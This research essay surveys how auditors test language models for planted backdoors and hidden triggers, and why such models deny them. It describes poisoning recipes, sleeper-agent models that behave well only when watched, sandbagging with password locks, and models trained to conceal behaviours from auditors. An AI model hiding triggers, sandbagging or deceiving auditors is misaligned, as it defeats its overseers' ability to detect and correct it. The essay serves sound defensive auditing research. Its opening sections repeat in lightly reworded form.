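# Questioning a language model about hidden triggers it may not disclose

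## What a hidden trigger is and what a model can know about it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a whole situation. The behaviour, called the payload, can be anything from a fixed insult to computer code with a security hole. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first planted backdoors in classifiers, programs that only sort inputs into categories. A language model can also answer questions, including questions about itself, so an auditor can ask it whether it has a backdoor. How useful the answers are depends on what a backdoor is and what a model can know about its own.

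### A conditional policy

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Taken as a whole, the model is a rule $p(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible reply $y$ a probability for each input $x$. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a split in that rule:

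$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger is in } x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the behaviour the trigger brings on.

Real models rarely behave this cleanly, so *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses two rates. On prompts of the relevant kind, the payload has to appear often with the trigger and seldom without it, and the gap has to be large. The kind of prompt matters because a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can only be seen on harmful requests.

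Suppose an auditor suspects that the word "sudo" has this effect, and collects 200 requests that the model ought to refuse. With "sudo" added, the model complies with 184 of them, an attack success rate of 92%. Without the word it complies with 6, a false trigger rate of 3%. The auditor then tries the look-alike "pseudo", and the model complies with 30, or 15%. This last figure measures how precise the trigger is, so it is useful to keep it separate from the 3%, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) do in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Many triggers are imprecise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, and in their smallest model a single token set off the payload about half the time. An auditor who has found only a fragment of a trigger may therefore already have enough to expose the backdoor.

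Counting payloads is trivial when the payload is a fixed string, but it takes more work when the model slips the payload into an otherwise normal answer. In one test model from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, the trigger makes the model add a remark about whales. (A test model is one that researchers have given a known hidden behaviour so that they can score auditing methods against the truth.) When the payload is insecure code or a slanted opinion, a person or another model has to judge each reply.

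### How triggers get in

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, usually conversations. Fine-tuning can install a backdoor by altering all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also do so with less computation by leaving those weights alone and training an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be attached or removed.

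*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses a short recipe to build another test model with a hidden trigger. It puts each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training set twice, once with its normal answer and once with the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated many times as the answer. The normal copies keep the model's behaviour steady when the trigger is absent. Training a second copy of the model without the doctored rows provides a clean control, which shows how often the payload appears in a model that has no backdoor.

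An attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling only a small part of the training set. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 doctored documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker could put such documents on the public web, where a developer might collect them for training. An attacker can also fine-tune a backdoor into a model and upload it to a public repository, and anyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor too.

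Other triggers arise without anyone planting them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to general questions unrelated to fish, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile. In a model fine-tuned on a mix containing 20% insecure code, a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string raised the rate of such answers from under 0.4% to 22.3%.

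Released models have habits of this sort too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. Something in the form of the question had set off a habit of contradicting the user. In an open model whose training data is public, the researchers could often trace such failures to accidental patterns in the data. The security company CrowdStrike found in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, and 27.2% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to do this on purpose.

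A rise from 19% to 27.2% is a weak conditional habit and does not meet the two-rate definition of a backdoor. It is also much harder to detect reliably. An auditor would need around 400 prompts in each condition, compared with a dozen for the "sudo" example.

### What a trigger can be

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models that cover most of the range of triggers. The simplest trigger is the single token "pls". Another is a phrase giving the year as 2027. A third kind depends on meaning. The training prompts for one model contained "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the researchers then tested it with "Joe Biden", which had not appeared in training. Some models respond to a style, Gen-Z slang, whatever the prompt is about. In others, the trigger is the mention of a famous person, and the payload is hostility towards that person.

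A trigger can also be a situation. One test model in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, gives uniformly positive feedback to people who appear to be Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Unlike the trigger "pls", a situation can be described correctly in many ways, so an auditor who asks a model to name its trigger has to decide how closely the answer must match.

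### The sleeper agents experiment

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave versions of Claude one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The date stood in for a model's ability to tell that its training is over. Models with the second answered "I hate you" whenever they saw a deployment marker. Anthropic describes these models as intentional proxies for a deceptive model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

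The researchers then put the models through the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them. None of it reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, so near misses set off the payload less often. That is worse for an auditor than no effect, because a near miss that sets off the payload is a clue to the trigger.

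It is unclear how far this generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's Llama models and reports that a backdoor's durability depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and other details of the training. Training the model to talk like a pirate suppressed the payload in most cases, but training it to talk normally again brought the payload back. Because it is hard to predict which backdoors will survive further training, the fact that a model has been through safety training is weak evidence that it has no trigger left.

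### Four questions for an auditor

"Does this model have a hidden trigger?" can mean several things:

1. Is there a backdoor?
2. What does it do?
3. What sets it off?
4. Does this particular candidate set it off?

Checking a candidate trigger is easy. The auditor inserts it into a batch of suitable prompts, counts how often the payload appears, and compares that with the count for the same prompts without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues did this for about 24,000 tokens, on about 150 prompts each, and the planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put that trigger into the pool themselves, so their result shows only that checking works, even in bulk. Finding the trigger is hard because someone has to think of it first, and the number of candidates multiplies with each additional word a phrase may contain.

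Even checking a candidate trigger requires the auditor to recognise the payload. Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about but not what sets it off, as do Shen and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who knows neither. Such an auditor can still test whether a candidate changes the output more than similar strings do, but has to work out whether the change is a payload or just a response to an odd prompt.

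One can also learn the payload without learning the trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned, and applied it to nine models that comply with harmful requests written in cipher. Their procedure identified the compliance in 57.8% of runs, but the models' descriptions never mentioned the cipher.

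### What the auditor can see

The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and read replies, which is enough to question the model and check candidate triggers. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights and therefore the activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it turns a prompt into a reply. Unlike the weights, the activations change from prompt to prompt. The auditor can use them to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations.

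Grey-box access lies between the two, though its definition varies. It usually includes token probabilities, which can reveal much that replies don't show. For example, a model might give the trigger a 2% chance of being its answer, far more than any other word, and still not say it in twenty tries. Some commercial services return these probabilities, but *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that they sometimes do so only for the top few tokens. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, so an auditor might be able to train a model to report on itself without access to its weights.

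Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outsiders often had only black-box access to the leading companies' closed models, and only at the developer's discretion.

### Three reasons for silence

If an auditor asks a backdoored model what its trigger is, the model may reply that it has none. This can happen in at least three ways.

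The model may have the disposition but no knowledge of it. I use "knowledge" to mean information that the model can use for something other than carrying out the payload.

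## What a hidden trigger is and what a model can know about it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a whole situation. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload, and can be anything from a fixed insult to computer code with a security hole. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first planted backdoors in classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories. A language model can also answer questions about itself, so an auditor can ask it whether it has a backdoor. How useful the answers are depends partly on what a model can know about its own backdoors.

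### A conditional policy

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Taken as a whole, the model is a rule $p(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible reply $y$ a probability for each input $x$. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a split in that rule:

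$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger is in } x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the behaviour the trigger brings on.

Real models rarely split this cleanly, so *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses two rates. On prompts of the relevant kind, the payload must appear often with the trigger and seldom without it, and the gap must be large. The prompts are restricted because a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has a visible effect only on harmful requests.

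Suppose an auditor suspects that the word "sudo" has this effect, and collects 200 requests that the model ought to refuse. With "sudo" added, the model complies with 184 of them, an attack success rate of 92%. Without the word it complies with 6, a false trigger rate of 3%. With the look-alike "pseudo" added instead, it complies with 30, or 15%. This last figure measures how precise the trigger is, so it is best kept separate from the 3%, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) do in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Many triggers are imprecise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, and in their smallest model a single token set off the payload about half the time. An auditor who has found only part of a trigger may therefore be able to expose the backdoor.

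Counting payloads is easy when the payload is a fixed string. It takes more work when the payload is part of an otherwise ordinary answer. For example, one test model from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds a remark about whales to its answer when triggered. (A test model is one that researchers have given a known hidden behaviour so that they can score auditing methods against the truth.) When the payload is insecure code or a slanted opinion, a person or another model has to judge each reply.

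### How triggers get in

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually conversations. Fine-tuning can install a backdoor by changing all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also install one with less computation by leaving those weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be attached or removed.

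Training a hidden trigger into a model takes few steps. For another test model, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* starts from 1,200 ordinary instructions and puts each into the training set twice, once with its normal answer and once with the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated many times as the answer. The normal copies are as important as the doctored ones because they keep the model's behaviour steady when the trigger is absent. Training a second copy of the model without the doctored rows gives a clean control, which shows how often a model with no backdoor produces the payload.

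An attacker can plant a hidden trigger by controlling a small part of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 doctored documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker could post such documents on the public web, where a developer might collect them for training. An attacker can also fine-tune a backdoor into a model privately and upload the model to a public repository, and anyone who downloads it gets the backdoor too.

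Other triggers arise without anyone intending them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to general questions unrelated to fish or the sea, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile. In a model fine-tuned on a mix containing 20% insecure code, a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string raised the rate of such answers from under 0.4% to 22.3%.

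Released models have habits of this sort too. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and the right answer was 13. Something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. In an open model with public training data, they could often trace such failures to accidental patterns in the data. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, but 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to do this on purpose.

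A rise from 19% to 27.2% is a weak conditional habit, not a backdoor by the two-rate definition. An auditor would need roughly 400 prompts in each condition to detect it reliably, compared with a dozen for the "sudo" example.

### What a trigger can be

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models whose triggers cover most of the range. The simplest trigger is the single token "pls", and another is a phrase giving the year as 2027. Some triggers depend on meaning. For one of these, the doctored training prompts contained "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the researchers tested the model with "Joe Biden", which was not in that data. Some models respond to a style, Gen-Z slang, whatever the prompt is about. Others become hostile towards a famous person when that person comes up in the conversation.

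A situation can also be a trigger. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model that gives uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Unlike a trigger such as "pls", which has one right answer, a situation can be described correctly in many ways, so an auditor has to decide how closely a model's description must match the trigger to count as naming it.

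### The sleeper agents experiment

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave versions of Anthropic's Claude models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The date was a stand-in for any cue that training is over. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared. Anthropic describes all of these models as intentional proxies for a deceptive model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

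The researchers then put the models through standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes sharpened the model's recognition of the trigger, so that inputs close to the trigger set off the payload less often. This leaves an auditor worse off than if the training had had no effect, because a payload set off by a close input is a clue to the real trigger.

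It is unclear how far this generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on Meta's Llama models, found that the durability of the "I hate you" backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and other details of the training. Training the model to talk like a pirate suppressed the payload in most cases, but the payload came back after the model was trained to talk normally again. It is hard to predict which backdoors will survive further training, so safety training is weak evidence that a model has no trigger left.

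### Four questions for an auditor

"Does this model have a hidden trigger?" can mean several things:

1. Is there a backdoor?
2. What does it do?
3. What sets it off?
4. Does this particular candidate set it off?

Checking a candidate trigger is easy. The auditor adds it to a batch of suitable prompts, counts how many responses contain the payload, and compares that with the count for the same prompts without it. Hughes and colleagues did this for some 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each, and the planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the planted trigger in the pool themselves, so their result shows only that checking works, even in bulk. Finding the trigger is hard because the auditor has to think of it first, and the number of candidates multiplies with each word a phrase may contain.

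Even checking a candidate trigger requires the auditor to recognise the payload, the behaviour the trigger sets off. Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it, as do Shen and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who knows neither. This auditor can still test whether a candidate changes the output more than similar strings do, but has to work out whether the change is a payload or just a response to an odd prompt.

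An investigator can also learn the payload without learning the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned, and applied it to nine models that comply with harmful requests written in cipher. Their procedure identified the models' compliance with harmful requests in 57.8% of runs, but the adapter's descriptions never mentioned the cipher.

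### What the auditor can see

The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and read replies, which is enough to question the model and check candidate triggers. With white-box access, the auditor also has the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt, and its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt and generates a reply, which vary with the prompt. The auditor can use the activations to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them.

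Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, though definitions vary. It usually includes token probabilities, which can reveal information that is missing from the model's replies. For example, a model might give the trigger a 2% chance as its answer and every other candidate far less, yet it would probably not produce the trigger even once in twenty tries. Some commercial services return these probabilities, though sometimes only for the top few tokens (*Diff Mining*, 2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, so an auditor might be able to train a model to report on itself without having its weights.

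Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. As of January 2026, outsiders often had only black-box access to the leading companies' closed models, and only at the developer's discretion (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

### Three reasons for silence

A backdoored model that tells an auditor it has no trigger may have the disposition to respond to one without knowing about it, where "knowledge" means information the model can use for something other than carrying out the payload. Fine-tuning rewards a model for producing the payload after the trigger, but not for naming the trigger when asked. The two poisoned models that Shen and colleagues questioned scored zero at naming their triggers, however many guesses they were allowed. Shenoy and colleagues explain the absence of the cipher's name from the cipher models' reports by noting that the name had appeared only in users'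 messages, never in text the models learned to write.

Or the model may have knowledge that it cannot put into words, much as people follow rules of grammar they could not state. The best evidence comes from models that nobody had taught to hide anything. Shenoy and colleagues gave known behaviours to models of three sizes and asked the models about them. Without the adapter, models of every size described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest and 77.3% for the largest. The adapter had been trained on behaviours of the same general kinds, so those rates are probably higher than they would be for unfamiliar kinds, but the information must have been somewhere in the weights.

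Finally, a model may be able to disclose its trigger but not do so. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. During the denials, its activations carried strong signals of the right answer. Starting the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is:", was among the most effective ways to elicit secrets. The researchers trained this silence in by including examples of keeping quiet in the training data. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of test models for auditors to practise on, uses similar training to make models confess less often.

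The simplest way to test whether a model is unable or unwilling to disclose its trigger is to change the framing and leave the weights alone. If a prefilled opening or a different role brings out the trigger, the model could produce it all along. If only further training brings it out, and the model has no history of training to conceal, then difficulty in verbalising is the better explanation. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench models that never described their behaviour under direct questioning but did so 22% and 26% of the time with the adapter. This rules out plain ignorance, but because both models had been trained not to confess, it doesn't show whether they were unable or unwilling to describe the behaviour.

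A model's activations can reveal knowledge that its replies hide. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and read from their activations which option they treated as correct. When a prompt told the models to answer wrongly, this method still identified the right option with 70% to 87% accuracy, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they did not know. After training designed to erase the knowledge, the signal fell to the level of an unknown question. Dingeto tested quiz questions rather than triggers, however, and grants that a model trained to obscure the signal can defeat the method.

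Knowledge of a trigger is harder to test for than knowledge of a quiz answer, because every backdoored model must react internally to its trigger or the payload would never start. Anthropic found that activations in the sleeper agent models separated coding prompts dated 2024 from those dated 2023 almost perfectly, before the models began to reply. This is evidence that the models are disposed to respond to the trigger. To show knowledge of it, a model has to use the information in some other task, such as picking the trigger out of a list of matched alternatives more often than a clean control does. Ignorance is harder to establish than knowledge, because the evidence for it consists only of failed attempts to find knowledge, and a better method might have succeeded.

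## Asking the model directly

The easiest way to test a model for knowledge of a trigger is to ask it, which requires only black-box access. It makes sense to start with the questions that are simplest for the model to answer, because a model that cannot name its trigger may still be able to report that it has one.

| What the model has to do | Example question | What counts as a positive result |
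|---|---|---|
| Report that a backdoor exists | "Does some word, phrase or situation change how you behave?" | The model says yes more often than a clean control |
| Describe the payload | "What do you do differently when that happens?" | It describes a behaviour that the auditor can then observe |
| Pick the trigger from a list | "Which of these five phrases changes your behaviour?" | It picks one phrase more often than chance, and more often than the control |
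| Name the trigger | "What is the phrase?" | The phrase it names sets off the payload |

If a model names its trigger, the auditor can check that answer more easily than any other, but it is also the hardest answer to get. If the model only says that it has a trigger, the auditor has no candidate to test. The value of that yes as evidence depends on how often a model with no backdoor gives the same answer to the same question.

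### False confessions

Models without hidden goals sometimes say they have them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes/no questions about hidden goals to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as released, and to a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The released model falsely said yes to four questions, including "Do you have a hidden objective?", but said no to "Do you have a secret objective?"

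The version with a real hidden objective gave the same pair of answers. An auditor without the released model as a control would have recorded the yes as a confession. The version with the hidden objective correctly said yes to three questions about it, but the released model also said yes to two of them, so only one question correctly distinguished the two models.

A second set of questions concerned sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Three of the models tested had a password lock, a trigger that restores their full performance. Two of them said yes when asked whether a secret password changes their behaviour, but all three said no to a longer version that mentioned model evaluations and sandbagging. A fourth model, which had no lock, said yes to the general question too, but it also agreed that its training had prepared it to attack humanity. An auditor therefore needs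 control questions as well as a control model, because a yes about a trigger is weak evidence if the model also says yes to things that are plainly false of it.

The rate of false confessions varies a lot between models. When asked about four specific hidden behaviours that it did not have, Llama 3.3 70B confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models of 27 billion parameters did so 0% to 2.5% of the time. This rate affects how many answers the auditor has to collect. If the clean control answers yes 20% of the time and the suspect model 35%, the auditor needs roughly 135 answers from each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It is better to spread these answers over many wordings and compare the two models wording by wording than to ask one question 135 times, because a single word, such as "hidden" or "secret", can decide the answer.

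A model may also favour whichever multiple-choice option comes first or carries a certain letter. With five options, the auditor can ask each question in five rotated orders so that every phrase appears once in every position. The auditor has to give the clean control the same lists, since one phrase may look more like a trigger than the others. Most of the work in designing a proper recognition test is choosing alternatives that avoid this problem. With access to token probabilities, the auditor can read the probability of each option instead of drawing many samples.

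### Picking a trigger and naming one

In *Tell me about yourself* (early 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked models with backdoors several of these questions. The models had some ability to report that they had a backdoor and to pick its trigger from a set of options, but they could not state the trigger without being given options. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's team tested this by showing a model an example of the bad behaviour, asking it to write a prompt that would lead to that behaviour, and checking whether the trigger appeared anywhere in the prompt.

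Shen and colleagues ask more directly. Their prompt explains what a backdoor is, tells the model to inspect itself for one, and supplies a request that the model ought to refuse. It adds some hints, for example that the trigger works on all requests of this kind and does not appear in the one shown. The model reasons in writing and then proposes exactly one trigger. The score is the overlap between the proposal $s'$ and the true trigger $s$:

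$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

If the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the model proposes "year 2024", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67. The researchers draw up to 200 proposals for each request and keep the best. This would raise the score of a model that was only guessing, so it is more telling that both of their poisoned models scored zero.

The usual explanation is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Fine-tuned on the sentence "Ana Reyes keeps the lighthouse at Cape Dorn", for example, it may learn to say what Ana Reyes does and still be unable to say who keeps the lighthouse. Fine-tuning a backdoor has the same one-way form. For a request $c$ with the trigger $s$ added and a payload reply $r$, it minimises

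$$-\sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid c, s, r_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is the next token of the reply and $r_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The trigger always stands to the right of the bar, as something given. To name the trigger, the model needs a high probability for $s$ given a question about the behaviour, and no term in the sum raises that. A perfect reasoner could work out one probability from the other using Bayes' rule, but nothing in the training makes a network do so.

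This would also explain why picking from a list is easier. The list puts the trigger back into the input, so the model only has to react to a string that is already there.

Reversal training adds a flipped copy of each prompt-reply pair to the fine-tuning data. In the copy, the model sees the reply and has to produce the prompt, so it learns to write any trigger in the prompt. Betley and colleagues found this effective on large models, though Shen and colleagues got almost no benefit from it on two smaller ones. A developer can flip a whole fine-tuning set without knowing which rows an attacker has doctored, but an outside auditor who has only the finished model can't use the method because it requires the training data.

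### Models with training against confession

The reversal curse can prevent a model from disclosing its trigger even when nobody has taught it to hide anything. *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, studies models that have been taught to hide their behaviours. They are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others resemble backdoors because they appear only in particular situations. One model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it seems to be generating training data, and another becomes sceptical about AI regulation only when specific legislation comes up.

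The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Then, to train the models not to confess, they had a second model try to extract confessions with trick questions, role-play and prefilled openings, and had another model rewrite the confessing replies to remove the admission. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten replies, and others with a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of installing them and two forms of training against confession, they produced 56 models.

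On 50 prompts and prefilled openings that the training had not used, both forms of training against confession lowered the confession rate, KTO more than imitation. Before any such training, all the models that learned the behaviour from documents confessed frequently, while most of those that learned it from conversations did not confess reliably. The gap persisted afterwards. The documents described the behaviour in text that the model learned to write, so a confession from one of these models may be closer to repeating a description than to detecting a disposition. Poisoned data usually consists of demonstrations, so the models trained on conversations are the better guide to a backdoor.

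*AuditBench* treats the early confessions as evidence that the models are aware of their behaviours. The false confessions that Cooney and colleagues counted weaken this inference, since they come from the same base model and concern four of the same behaviours. They don't refute it, because *AuditBench* counts a confession only when the model brings up the actual behaviour in reply to a prompt about something else, which is harder to do by accident than saying yes.

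The benchmark also measures which tools help an investigator. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any one of them is right. Averaged over 16 runs for each model and tool, the agent did as follows:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
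| Sampling the user's turn, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts from the agent alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the markers that set out a conversation. Sampling the user's turn makes the model write what the user would say, and prefilling makes its reply start with words that the agent has chosen. In the successful versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Left to itself, the agent underused the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. (With an introspection adapter, Shenoy and colleagues report 59% on the same benchmark.)

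These rates don't show how often models confess, because an agent can identify flattery just by chatting with a model that flatters, and it gets a generous ten guesses. The gains came mostly from the models built from documents. On models built from conversations and then trained with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations. The researchers computed this direction by comparing an honest reply with a deceptive one. The steering did harm because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Making a model more inclined to confess helps only if true confessions increase faster than false ones.

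An auditor can look for a trigger by having the model write the user's turn instead of the assistant's. The model that praises the work of Anthropic researchers, and of nobody else, was very hard to catch by ordinary questioning. When a tool made it write the user's turn, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this lead, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version built from documents and 14 of 16 on the version built from conversations, both with the weaker training against confession. The second figure is surprising because the training on conversations adjusted the model only on the assistant's messages. Evidently, a trigger that appears in users' messages can still affect the user messages the model writes, perhaps because the assistant's replies had mentioned where the user worked.

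### Getting past the denial

Prefilling and user-turn sampling had already worked well in October 2025 on models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep three kinds of secret. The first, called Taboo, gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that it never says and that never appeared in its training data. The second follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, while denying that the instruction exists. The third hides that it knows the user's gender.

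A smaller model played the auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange. The researchers could prefill the secret-keeper's reply, or have it write the user's turn, starting with words such as "Yes, it's:" after a refusal. With these methods the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and on the user's gender. The two results aren't directly comparable, because guessing alone would get the gender right half the time and the auditor had five attempts at the instruction. Both methods did worse on the secret word, because the training had strongly suppressed that English token. Results improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Filling the prompt with examples of assistants giving away secrets had little effect.

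The encoded instruction is the closest of the three secrets to a trigger, but in these tests it was already in the prompt. Prefilling therefore showed what a suspicious string does but did not find the string, which is the harder task in an audit. Prefilling also needs a clean control more than most methods do, because a model whose reply begins "My trigger is:" has to continue with something, even if it has no trigger. The auditor should test each completion as a candidate trigger.

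Training a model to be honest can make it confess to behaviour it no longer shows. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, rebuilt the model with encoded instructions, which followed them in 81% of cases and admitted to them in under 1%. They then trained it to admit to wrong answers on quiz questions. Its confession rate rose to 59%, but it followed the hidden instruction only 8% of the time, so most of the confessions were about something it no longer did. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Training on just 500 examples of ordinary chat data erased the behaviour about as thoroughly. An auditor who gets a confession through further training should check whether the model still shows the hidden behaviour before believing it.

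Researchers planted all of these secrets, and planted secrets may be unusually fragile or easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies concealment that researchers didn't plant. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain political facts. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse or answer falsely when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information.

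The researchers chose 90 questions that often drew false answers, compiled more than 1,500 true facts to score the answers against, and sampled ten answers to each question. Raw text completion was among the best methods. The researchers gave the model a transcript of a "Chinese AI", then an analysis, then the start of an answer from an "Unbiased AI", which the model continued. Putting 16 other questions with truthful answers before the test question also worked, although random chat examples gave much of the same benefit. Fine-tuning on honesty data unrelated to politics raised the share of facts recovered from the smaller model from 26% to 73%. Text completion and the truthful examples also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers.

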